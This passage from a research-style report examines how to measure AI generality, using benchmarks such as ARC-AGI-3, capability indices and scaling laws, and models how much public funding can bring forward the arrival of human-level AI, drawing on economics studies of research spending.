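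A stronger reply is that methods developed for perception can spread to other problems. Nobody can write down complete rules for what a dog looks like, so vision researchers had good reason to try software that learned from examples. Once neural networks worked well on photographs, researchers tried them on almost everything else. By this argument, perception research deserves credit for its methods rather than its scores. If TNO had added another hundred handwritten rules about verbs to CORTEX, its system for labeling actions in video, the system's scores might have risen just as much without helping anyone outside video recognition.

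### New cases and untrained tasks

A basic test of generality is to try a system on new *kinds* of case, because new items of a familiar kind can be too easy. The tester holds back a whole category during training, such as every sample written by a doctor for a program that reads handwriting. If the program does far worse on that category, it has probably learned the quirks of its training samples. CORTEX did badly on this sort of test, barely beating a fixed guess on new enactments.

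Networks trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection used in the 2012 contest, also struggled with unfamiliar cases. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues in Tübingen, Germany, showed such networks a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, and the networks tended to answer "elephant". The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports an even sharper failure from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a puzzle game when it used software that people had written to help it with that game, but it scored zero on an unfamiliar game with the same software.

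Even a narrow system can pass this test. A camera might read license plates from every country, including those missing from its training data, and still do nothing else. It is also hard to find a kind of case that is new to a model trained on much of the web.

Transfer is better evidence. To measure it, a tester gives the system a task that nobody trained it to do and compares its performance with that of software built for the task. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's report that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had become much better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it had never explicitly trained on. In a simulation of a two-armed robot, it beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on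 another robotics test and Fable 5.2 scored 75.

This is impressive because both companies built these models mainly to work with text, code and images. The weak point is the word "explicitly", because outsiders can't inspect the training data. A model trained on thousands of robot manuals and control programs starts with some relevant knowledge, as does a person who picks up an unfamiliar tool.

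### Learning efficiency

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows, how much practice it gets and how unfamiliar the tasks are. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or handwritten rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, similarly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

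The foundation's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this. The first two are sets of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The third, released in March 2026, has 135 small games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the goal and then reach it. Chollet and his colleagues (2026) kept language and outside knowledge out of the games so that a model could not rely on having been trained on the web.

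For each level, the score depends on the number of moves. If *h* is the number used by the second-best of ten first-time human players, and *a* is the number used by the AI,

score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.

For example, if the person needed 15 moves and the AI needed 30, the AI scores 25 percent, the square of 15/30. Because the ratio is squared, an AI that tries everything until something works gets a low score.

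At the launch, every frontier model scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43 percent in May, and that models often understood what a single move did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Scores then rose very quickly. The table combines figures from ARC Prize, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

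| Model | Standard setup | With the company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 has the best score on the standard setup, at 81.2 percent. In that setup, ARC Prize lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The companies' features also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarize long histories. Chollet accepts features that a company offers to all its customers, but rejects software that people have written for the benchmark. Accepting those features seems fair, since human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

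With those features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. It was the first model to learn small, unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people. But ARC Prize says this does not amount to AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. In July, before GPT-6 Astra came out, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game that was longer than these games.

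Counting moves also leaves out computing and earlier training. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game, plus bonuses.

Developers can also train for a test once its format is public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives this as a possible explanation for why Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the record to 30.2 percent. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. It scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

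Even a very small network can do well on the older puzzles. Faisal reports that one with 76 million weights, only slightly more than AlexNet, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would expect a network that small to be good at much else. The best contest entry scored 91.25 percent on the private version, compared with 24 percent for the previous year's winner. The foundation plans to release a fourth test, on inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

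### Breadth across abilities

Another approach is to measure many abilities and add up the results. Hendrycks and colleagues start from a standard theory of human intelligence and give up to 10 points for each of ten abilities. These are general knowledge, reading and writing, math, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. In that order, GPT-5's score in 2025 was

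9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57.

We can use the same scheme to see how much perfect perception would be worth. Accurate speech transcription counts for 4 points. Visual perception, which includes describing pictures and short videos and noticing anything odd in them, counts for another 4. A machine that did both flawlessly and nothing else would score

4 + 4 = 8.

GPT-4 scored 27 with no points for vision or hearing. By this measure, it was more than three times as general as a machine that could recognize everything. However, vision and hearing supplied 10 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, so perception was a large part of the improvement once there was a general system to use it.

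The total score depends heavily on choices that have little to do with AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the underlying theory is well established but does not settle how to adapt human tests to machines, weight the abilities or combine them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which fits awkwardly with adding up points. If the overall score were the lowest of the ten ability scores instead of their sum, GPT-5 would get zero, because it could not store long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing all ten scores.

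### A common factor across benchmarks

A statistician might instead check whether models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. If they do, a single number can summarize much of the pattern. Epoch AI calculates such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from 41 benchmarks. The index can compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks, as long as the sets overlap enough to show which benchmarks are harder.

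The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, is close to the one CAISI uses to compare Chinese and American models, but it also gives each benchmark a steepness *α*. For a model of capability *C* and a benchmark of difficulty *D*,

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*α*(*C* − *D*)).

On a steep benchmark, a slightly better model scores much higher, so the benchmark soon stops being useful for telling models apart. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the published scores.

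Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall. It scored 170 on math and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The overall score doesn't show these differences. *General capability*, a forum essay, compares the score's units to IQ points, because a five-point gain at one level need not equal a five-point gain at another.

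The index also works better for comparing models with one another than with people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that it is difficult to put people and AI on one scale because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI. It proposes estimating four separate abilities for each test-taker instead. A high index score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organization expects of an employee.

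The scores may also move together because companies that spend more on training usually improve their models at many things at once. If one of these companies trained separate networks for chess, tax and French, their scores would rise together too. A common factor is therefore better evidence of generality when one model takes all the tests than when researchers combine results from separate specialist models.

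### Testing the method

None of these tests can establish whether a narrow system uses a promising method. For that, one useful check is whether its results keep improving with more data and computing, without people adding new parts by hand. Researchers can train the same kind of system at several sizes and plot the errors. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu did this for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. The errors fell in a fairly regular way as the number of training examples, *n*, increased:

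error ≈ *k* × *n*^−*b*.

Here *k* and *b* are constants for each task. If *b* is 0.3, ten times as much data cuts the error in half. It is encouraging when this works for several unrelated tasks, because it suggests the method does not depend on a peculiarity of one of them.

CORTEX did much worse by this standard, because more training examples for its last stage could not correct a mistake made in an earlier one. Today's models may also use special-purpose parts, but they can build some of them themselves. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle fights and predict the guards' patrols.

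But scaling up can also improve a method that doesn't lead to general capability. In 2007, Google researchers were still getting better translations by training n-gram models on more text, up to about 2 trillion words. The models remained tables of short word sequences, and no amount of text would have enabled them to follow an argument across a page.

Another check is whether other fields adopt the method without changing it much. Convolutional networks like AlexNet soon spread to medical scans, and AlphaGo used them to evaluate Go positions, treating the board somewhat like a picture. The transformer spread from translation to images, speech and protein structure prediction.

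A method's adoption across many fields can also be misleading evidence of general capability. Hidden Markov models spread from speech recognition to gene finding, and one Mind's Eye team used them for verbs, but they did not become the basis of general AI. Expert systems were fashionable in medicine, geology and finance in the 1980s, and every science uses linear regression. The evidence is stronger when a single trained network can do work from several fields, or when training it in one field improves its results in another.

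### Four systems compared

The table applies these tests to CORTEX, two other perception systems and the frontier models of late 2026. The breadth figures for the three older kinds of system are upper limits based on Hendrycks and colleagues' point scheme.

| Test | Video verbs (CORTEX, 2012) | Speech recognition (1990s) | Image networks (AlexNet, 2012) | Frontier models (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
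| New kinds of case | Very weak | Weak outside familiar types of speech | Mixed | Strong, even in unfamiliar games |
| Untrained tasks | None | None | None without further training | Many, including robot control |
| Learning efficiency | Low | Low | Low | Better than most people in small games |
| Breadth | Under 4 | At most 4 | Under 4 | At least 57, GPT-5's score in 2025 |
| Common factor | Too narrow to measure | Too narrow to measure | Too narrow to measure | 166 for GPT-6 Astra |
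| Gains from more data and computing | Limited by hand-built stages | Large, but for one task | Large | Large, across many tasks |
| Adoption in other fields | Little | Wide | Very wide | Very wide |

The older systems look similarly narrow on the first five tests, though AlexNet coped better than CORTEX with new kinds of case. The last two rows show a much larger gap between AlexNet and CORTEX, but they also make 1990s speech recognition look better than its statistical models of sound justified. Its language models mattered more in the long run, although they were the cruder part.

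### What people could have known at the time

Anyone who read TNO's paper in 2012 could have seen CORTEX's weaknesses and immediately questioned DARPA's claim that year of performance "comparable to humans". It was harder to predict that hand-built vision systems in general would soon be obsolete, because AlexNet's contest result didn't come until that autumn.

AlexNet was just as obviously narrow, because it could only sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The first good evidence of how widely its method applied came soon after, in 2013, when researchers at Berkeley used the visual features AlexNet had learned to recognize bird species and types of scene, with little extra training. By then a careful funder could reasonably have bet on neural networks for most kinds of perception. Betting that they would lead to machines that write programs and discuss tax law would have been much more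 speculative, because the transformer was still four years away.

Speech recognition is the hardest case to judge fairly. In 1995 an observer could have known that the recognizers only transcribed speech and that they improved with more data. But there was little reason to see next-word prediction as a route to general AI, because the n-gram models that did it could use only the two previous words. Researchers who dismissed n-grams as a theory of language were right, and it would be unfair to blame them or DARPA for not foreseeing what a neural network trained on much of the web would do with the same task.

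The position is almost reversed for the frontier models of 2026. Their generality is easy to demonstrate, since one model can be tested on physics, robot arms and unfamiliar games in the same afternoon. It is still uncertain whether the same methods will also produce a model that learns a job over several months and remembers it, though the answer will probably be obvious to people in 2036.

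## How much public funding shifts the date

Even when we know what a program's software could do, each case allows only a rough guess at how much sooner it arrived because of public money. Comparing the cases helps, and so does then looking at other fields, where economists have measured the effects of public research with better methods.

### What lasted

The last column of this table contains judgments, not measurements.

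| Program and cost | Type of funding | What lasted | Effect on the date of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA's laboratory grants (millions of dollars a year) | Open-ended | Trained researchers, university departments, search methods | Slightly earlier |
| Fifth Generation ($400 million) | Targeted | Skills in Japan's computer industry | Little or none |
| Strategic Computing ($1 billion) | Targeted | Self-driving researchers, experience with parallel computers | Small |
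| Speech and language contests | Shared tests | Recordings, texts, scoring methods | Small, though speech recognition gained a few years |
| Mind's Eye ($28 million) | Targeted | A hard set of test videos | Too small to measure |
| Neural networks after 1986 (CIFAR's part was $10 million) | Open-ended | Backpropagation, AlexNet, students | Possibly a few years, but probably less |
| AI Next ($2 billion, much of it not new) | Targeted | Common-sense questions, ways to limit forgetting | A few months at most |
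| China's state support (total unknown) | Mixed | University graduates, facial-recognition companies | Unclear |
| Genesis Mission (over $5 billion) | Grants and infrastructure | Too early to tell | Almost none so far |

A program's cost is a poor guide to its effect. The results that lasted were mostly ones people could use without the program, such as a published algorithm, a set of recordings with a scoring rule, or a graduate who could change jobs. Microsoft, for example, was still testing its speech software on an old collection of phone calls in 2016. Custom-built machines fared much worse, and Japan's inference machines have no use today.

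The evidence that open-ended grants work best is limited. ARPA made its open-ended grants when hardly anyone else was paying for AI research, so they might have seemed successful whatever their terms. CIFAR's program is only one case, but it is better evidence because companies had plenty of money by 2004 and mostly chose not to spend it on neural networks.

### A model of the date shift

A simple model helps explain why the same amount of money can matter a lot in one decade and hardly at all in another. It is only an illustration, because nobody knows how much research human-level AI requires.

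Suppose a milestone arrives once the field's research effort reaches a certain level. Private effort grows at a continuous rate *g*, which means it multiplies by *e*^*g* each year. Public money adds a lasting fraction *s*, so total effort is always 1 + *s* times as large as private effort. The field then reaches every level of effort early, by however long private growth would have taken to multiply effort by 1 + *s*:

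acceleration = ln(1 + *s*) / *g*.

If private effort doubles every year, *g* is ln 2, or about 0.69. Public funding that adds 5 percent to private effort then brings the milestone forward by 0.049 / 0.69 = 0.07 years, or about 26 days. If private effort grows by only 10 percent a year, *g* is about 0.095. Public funding that adds four times the private effort then brings the milestone forward by 1.61 / 0.095, or about 17 years. The first example is more like AI in the 2020s, and the second more like AI in the 1960s.

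Crowding out reduces *s*. If public money would add a fraction *s*₀ on paper, but a share *c* of it replaces private research or only raises pay, then

*s* = *s*₀ × (1 − *c*).

When public money attracts private money instead, *c* is negative. The table includes a case where each public dollar attracts another 64 cents of private money, roughly what one study of defense research implies for the aerospace industry.

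| What happens to private research | 5% added, effort doubling yearly | 400% added, effort growing 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 26 days | 17 years |
| Half the public money is lost to crowding out | 13 days | 11.5 years |
| Each public dollar attracts 64 cents | 42 days | 21 years |

A small program that loses half its money to crowding out loses half its gain, while a very large one loses only about a third. Crowding out therefore does proportionally more harm to a small public program in a busy field, where it is also most likely.

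A temporary increase in funding can shift the date much less than a lasting one. Suppose the milestone depends on all the research ever done, and a government doubles a field's effort from 1965 to 1975 and then stops. If private effort grows by 10 percent a year, it is about 117 times as large in 2025 as in 1975, so researchers in 2025 could do the decade's extra work in about 20 days.

### What the model leaves out

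The 20-day estimate is incomplete because the model treats all research as interchangeable, and sometimes a field needs a particular idea that nobody else would fund. Suppose a field will have done enough research to reach some milestone by 2030, except for one key idea that would not appear until 2035 without public money. A grant that produces the idea in 2028 brings the milestone forward by five years, however small the grant. If a company would have had the idea in 2029 anyway, the grant doesn't change the date. CIFAR's supporters have to argue that neural networks were more like the first case, and its critics that they were more like the second.

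The model also leaves out growth in the number of people who can do research, which happens as students become professors and train more students. If grants raised the growth of research effort from 10 to 11 percent a year for twenty years, effort would end up about 20 percent higher than otherwise. If that lead lasted, research effort would stay nearly two years ahead of where it would have been. This is probably the best defense of ARPA's early grants.

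Extra funding brings the date forward less when progress depends on computing power. If a problem needed only clever people, adding four times the private effort in 1965 might have solved it 17 years sooner, but not if the solution had to wait for graphics chips. The formula behind this estimate also doesn't account for dead ends in research.

### Higher pay or more research

Economists have tried to measure crowding out directly. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, started from the fact that most research spending goes to salaries. Training a physicist takes many years, so the number of researchers can't grow quickly when funding rises.

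Goolsbee compared federal research spending with survey data on the pay of scientists and engineers. Pay rose significantly when spending did, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defense. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) adds that the study covered 1968 to 1994 and that pay did not rise in the same way for civil, mining and chemical engineers, who did little defense work. This makes it less likely that something else was raising pay for all engineers.

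Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. That would make *c* between 0.23 and 0.33 and reduce the 26-day gain to between 17 and 20 days. Firms without government contracts also had to pay their engineers more, which gave them a reason to do less research.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, who were more likely to name talent than computing power as a limit on which projects they pursued. Taufer and colleagues report that 71 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41 percent in 2011. A government that wants more AI research therefore has to outbid companies for many of the people it needs, at least in the short run.

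But Goolsbee's starting point no longer describes the leading AI companies, which spend heavily on chips. Chip supply also responds slowly to demand, because factories take years to build. A large public program today might raise Nvidia's profits much as the Cold War raised aeronautical engineers' pay.

### Health grants and private patents

The benefits of public research may outweigh the higher pay if it also gives companies new ideas. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offers a good test of whether it does. Committees score grant applications, and each institute funds its applications in order of score until the money runs out. An application just above the cutoff is hardly better than one just below it, so which of the two gets funded is close to random.

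*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used this to identify research areas that had been lucky. If an area had ten applications close to the cutoff, about five would be expected to receive money, so an area where eight did had a windfall. The study then counted the later patents of drug and biotechnology companies in each area, including those that did not cite NIH-funded work, so that the total would reflect any private research the grants had displaced.

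An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more private patents, even after allowing for crowding out. Half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted.

That second finding probably carries over to AI better than the first. Researchers have similarly used ideas from image recognition in other kinds of AI, and the finding supports funding research without insisting on one application. But the number of patents is a poor guide to AI timelines, because drug companies depend on patents, while many important AI methods appeared in papers that anyone could use. An average is also a poor guide to rare successes. By the NIH figure, CIFAR's $10 million should have produced two or three patents, which would poorly reflect what its researchers did.

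### Defense research

Military research is a closer match for AI because the Defense Department funded much of the early AI work. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) covers 26 industries in the mostly rich countries of the OECD over 23 years, along with individual French firms.

Governments might fund industries that were about to expand anyway. To get around this, the economists used changes in each country's total defense research budget, which depend largely on wars, elections and terrorist attacks. They estimated how much of each change would go to an industry if its usual share stayed the same. An increase after a terrorist attack, for example, brings a lot of money to aerospace and very little to textiles, for reasons unrelated to either industry's prospects.

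On average, 10 percent more government-funded research led to 5 or 6 percent more private research in the same industry. The 64 cents in the table comes from American aerospace, where $3.0 billion of defense research in 2002 led to about $1.9 billion of private research. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries.

This seems to contradict Goolsbee, since higher pay alone would raise the cost of private research without increasing the amount. But The National Interest's *Note to Trump* quotes an earlier version of the study, which found that firms had employed more researchers. Both results could be right if pay rises first and the number of researchers grows later.

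Moretti and colleagues' percentages are a poor guide to AI today because they come from industries where government was a major funder, as it was in AI in 1970 but is not now. If the American government spent $5 billion a year on AI research, a 10 percent increase would be $500 million. Their percentages imply that private investment would then rise by 5 percent. Private American investment in AI was about $286 billion by the most recent count, so the rise would be more than $14 billion, an implausibly large effect for $500 million in grants.

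Even in those industries, the effect on productivity was small. American defense research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that this raised annual productivity growth by 0.005 percentage points.

### Public research and national productivity

Another problem with studies of single programs is that economists may pick atypical programs. Clancy raises this concern in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* and discusses research that avoids it by looking at federal funding as a whole.

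*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examines the significant changes in five major agencies' research budgets since the Second World War. It uses the history of each decision to identify changes that had little to do with the state of the economy, then tracks American productivity for up to 15 years after those changes, using data from 1948 to 2021.

A 1 percent increase in the country's stock of government-funded nondefense research eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2 percent. More people also earned doctorates in science and engineering after such an increase. The December 2025 version of the paper estimates the return at 140 to 210 percent, so an extra dollar in that stock adds roughly $1.40 to $2.10 to output each year. It attributes about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since World War II to government research.

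They found little sign that defense research led to lasting productivity gains within 15 years. Private research rose at first, as Moretti and colleagues would expect, but the increase later reversed. Secrecy may be part of the reason. Defense money also went mostly to developing products, while a larger share of the nondefense money went to basic research.

This doesn't settle how well the Pentagon's AI funding worked. Licklider's grants came from the Defense Department but paid for open research at universities, so they were more like civilian science funding. Strategic Computing, which funded an autonomous vehicle and a cockpit assistant for pilots, was closer to typical defense research.

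The one-fifth figure may not apply to AI because it is an estimate for the whole economy. Most of the nondefense increases went to NASA, followed by the NIH, and some of the productivity gain came through roads and schools that state and local governments built in the same years. If public research did supply a fifth of AI's progress, sixty years of progress would have taken seventy-five without it.

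The gains became statistically clear only 8 to 15 years after the increase in funding. At that pace, a basic research program that began in 2026 would show its main effects between 2034 and 2041. If human-level AI arrives before then, most of the program's benefits would come too late to affect the date.

### AI's own long-run record

The "AI winters", periods when funding and enthusiasm collapsed, might seem to offer a direct test. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, modeled AI's output over several decades as

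output = *A* × (computing)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8,

where *A* stands for everything else that affects productivity. Doubling the computing would raise output by 15 percent, and doubling the number of researchers would raise it by 74 percent. The winters of 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000 did not stand out from the long-run trend.

This is weak evidence that funding cuts hardly matter. Before 2000, the data has only one point per decade, so a slump from 1974 to 1980 could fall between two points. The model also uses the number of people in all computing occupations, not just those working on AI, so ARPA could have cut all its AI grants without changing that number much.

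Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from payroll's share of spending at American research organizations in general, so the exponents probably understate the importance of computing at today's AI companies.

### What AI researchers expected

In March 2009, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence estimated when AI would pass certain milestones, with and without a huge increase in funding. Their median date for an even chance of passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse well enough to seem human, was 2040.

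AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that respondents' predicted dates for human-level AI moved by only a few years when they imagined an extra $100 billion in funding. Because of a typo, the questionnaire sometimes gave the amount as $1 billion, so it is unclear how much some respondents had in mind. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, by Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), who ran the survey, describes the amount as $100 billion a year.

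Several respondents thought so much money would delay progress because researchers would turn to making money and running organizations. One expected it to corrupt the field and suppress dissent. Others thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and several cited the Fifth Generation as a warning against backing a single approach. They preferred modest grants for many groups.

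Goertzel and colleagues point out that the doubters would have benefited most from the money, so their doubts were probably sincere. But many of them worked outside the mainstream, and a preference for many small grants fits that position. The conference also attracted people who were already optimistic about general AI, and the sooner someone expects a breakthrough, the fewer years funding could save.

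The respondents' view that money matters little looks weaker now that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on larger neural networks and general capability has risen enormously. Still, $100 billion in 2009 would have gone to different people with different ideas. Most of the respondents favored combining many techniques in one system, and a crash program might have taken that approach.

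AI Impacts' larger *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked machine learning researchers to estimate how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade if one input had been smaller.

| Imagined change | Less progress (median answer) | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 71 |
| Half the effort on datasets | 40% | 71 |
| Half the funding | 40% | 68 |
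| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 64 |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |

If progress had been steady, 40 percent less of it over the decade would have left the field about four years behind. But the question covered all funding, from companies as well as governments. To estimate the effect of a smaller cut, we can assume that progress is proportional to funding raised to a fixed power. If that power is 0.74, halving the funding leaves 60 percent of the progress, and a 10 percent cut would set the field back about nine months over the decade. This estimate is calculated from a guess, though the people who made it were in the field at the time.

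Experts' dates are also very sensitive to wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) asked some researchers how many years it would take to reach an even chance of machines outdoing people at every task, and their answers implied 17 years. It asked others for the probability of this happening by fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years. The shift of "a few years" in the 2009 survey is much smaller than the gap between those two results, although each person in that survey answered for both scenarios, with and without the funding, which removes some of the noise.

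### Can public money slow a field down?

In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, J. Storrs Hall, who writes about nanotechnology, argues that federal money held that field back. He thinks established researchers relabeled their existing work to qualify for the money and pushed out the people who wanted to build machines from individual molecules. By the same logic, giving billions of dollars to a federal AI initiative would slow AI down.

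The mechanism is plausible, and something like it may have happened in AI in the 1970s, when symbolic AI dominated research funding. But it doesn't fully explain what happened to nanotechnology, because the research Hall wanted also faded in countries that had no program like the American one. Other fields have received large public budgets in Europe and Japan and are thriving. Bad incentives in one country can do real damage there, but they can't easily stop a promising technology everywhere for twenty years. Neural networks survived their unfashionable years partly because researchers in Canada, Switzerland and Japan did not all depend on the same officials.

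A Federal AI Initiative would probably do less harm today than Hall's logic suggests. Grants usually pay less than AI companies do, so the money would mostly support more students and professors. They might write more papers than reviewers have time to read, but they would have little effect on what the companies build next.

### Public and private shares today

Companies now dominate the field. According to Stanford's AI Index, industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that companies' share of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracks rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The leading models of 2026 all come from companies.

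The gap in spending is even wider. If the US government spent the Genesis Mission's entire $5 billion in one year, and all of it on general AI, it would add about 0.5 percent to the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies worldwide were investing in AI this spring. With AI computing growing 2.5 times a year, the formula gives

ln(1.005) / ln(2.5) = 0.0054 years,

or about two days. Investment in data centers is not the same as research effort, so nobody should take the two days literally, but no reasonable correction would turn them into years. Epoch AI's estimate that a national project could gain two years assumed a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars and control of most of the country's AI chips.

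Today's shares understate what public money contributes because they leave out where the companies' researchers trained, so American cuts to science in 2025 and 2026 could matter. ITIF's *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025) warns that cutting nondefense research would hurt productivity. It says that more than a quarter of the savings in the last three major rounds of deficit reduction came from research budgets.

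It is too soon to measure how the 2025 cuts have affected productivity. If the lags that Fieldhouse and Mertens found apply to cuts as well as increases, the main effects would appear between 2033 and 2040. Some effects should come sooner. Research that Fieldhouse and Mertens cite found that when universities lost federal grants, their researchers published less and started fewer high-tech companies. For AI, the first sign would probably be fewer doctoral students, and companies would have fewer graduates to hire a few years later.
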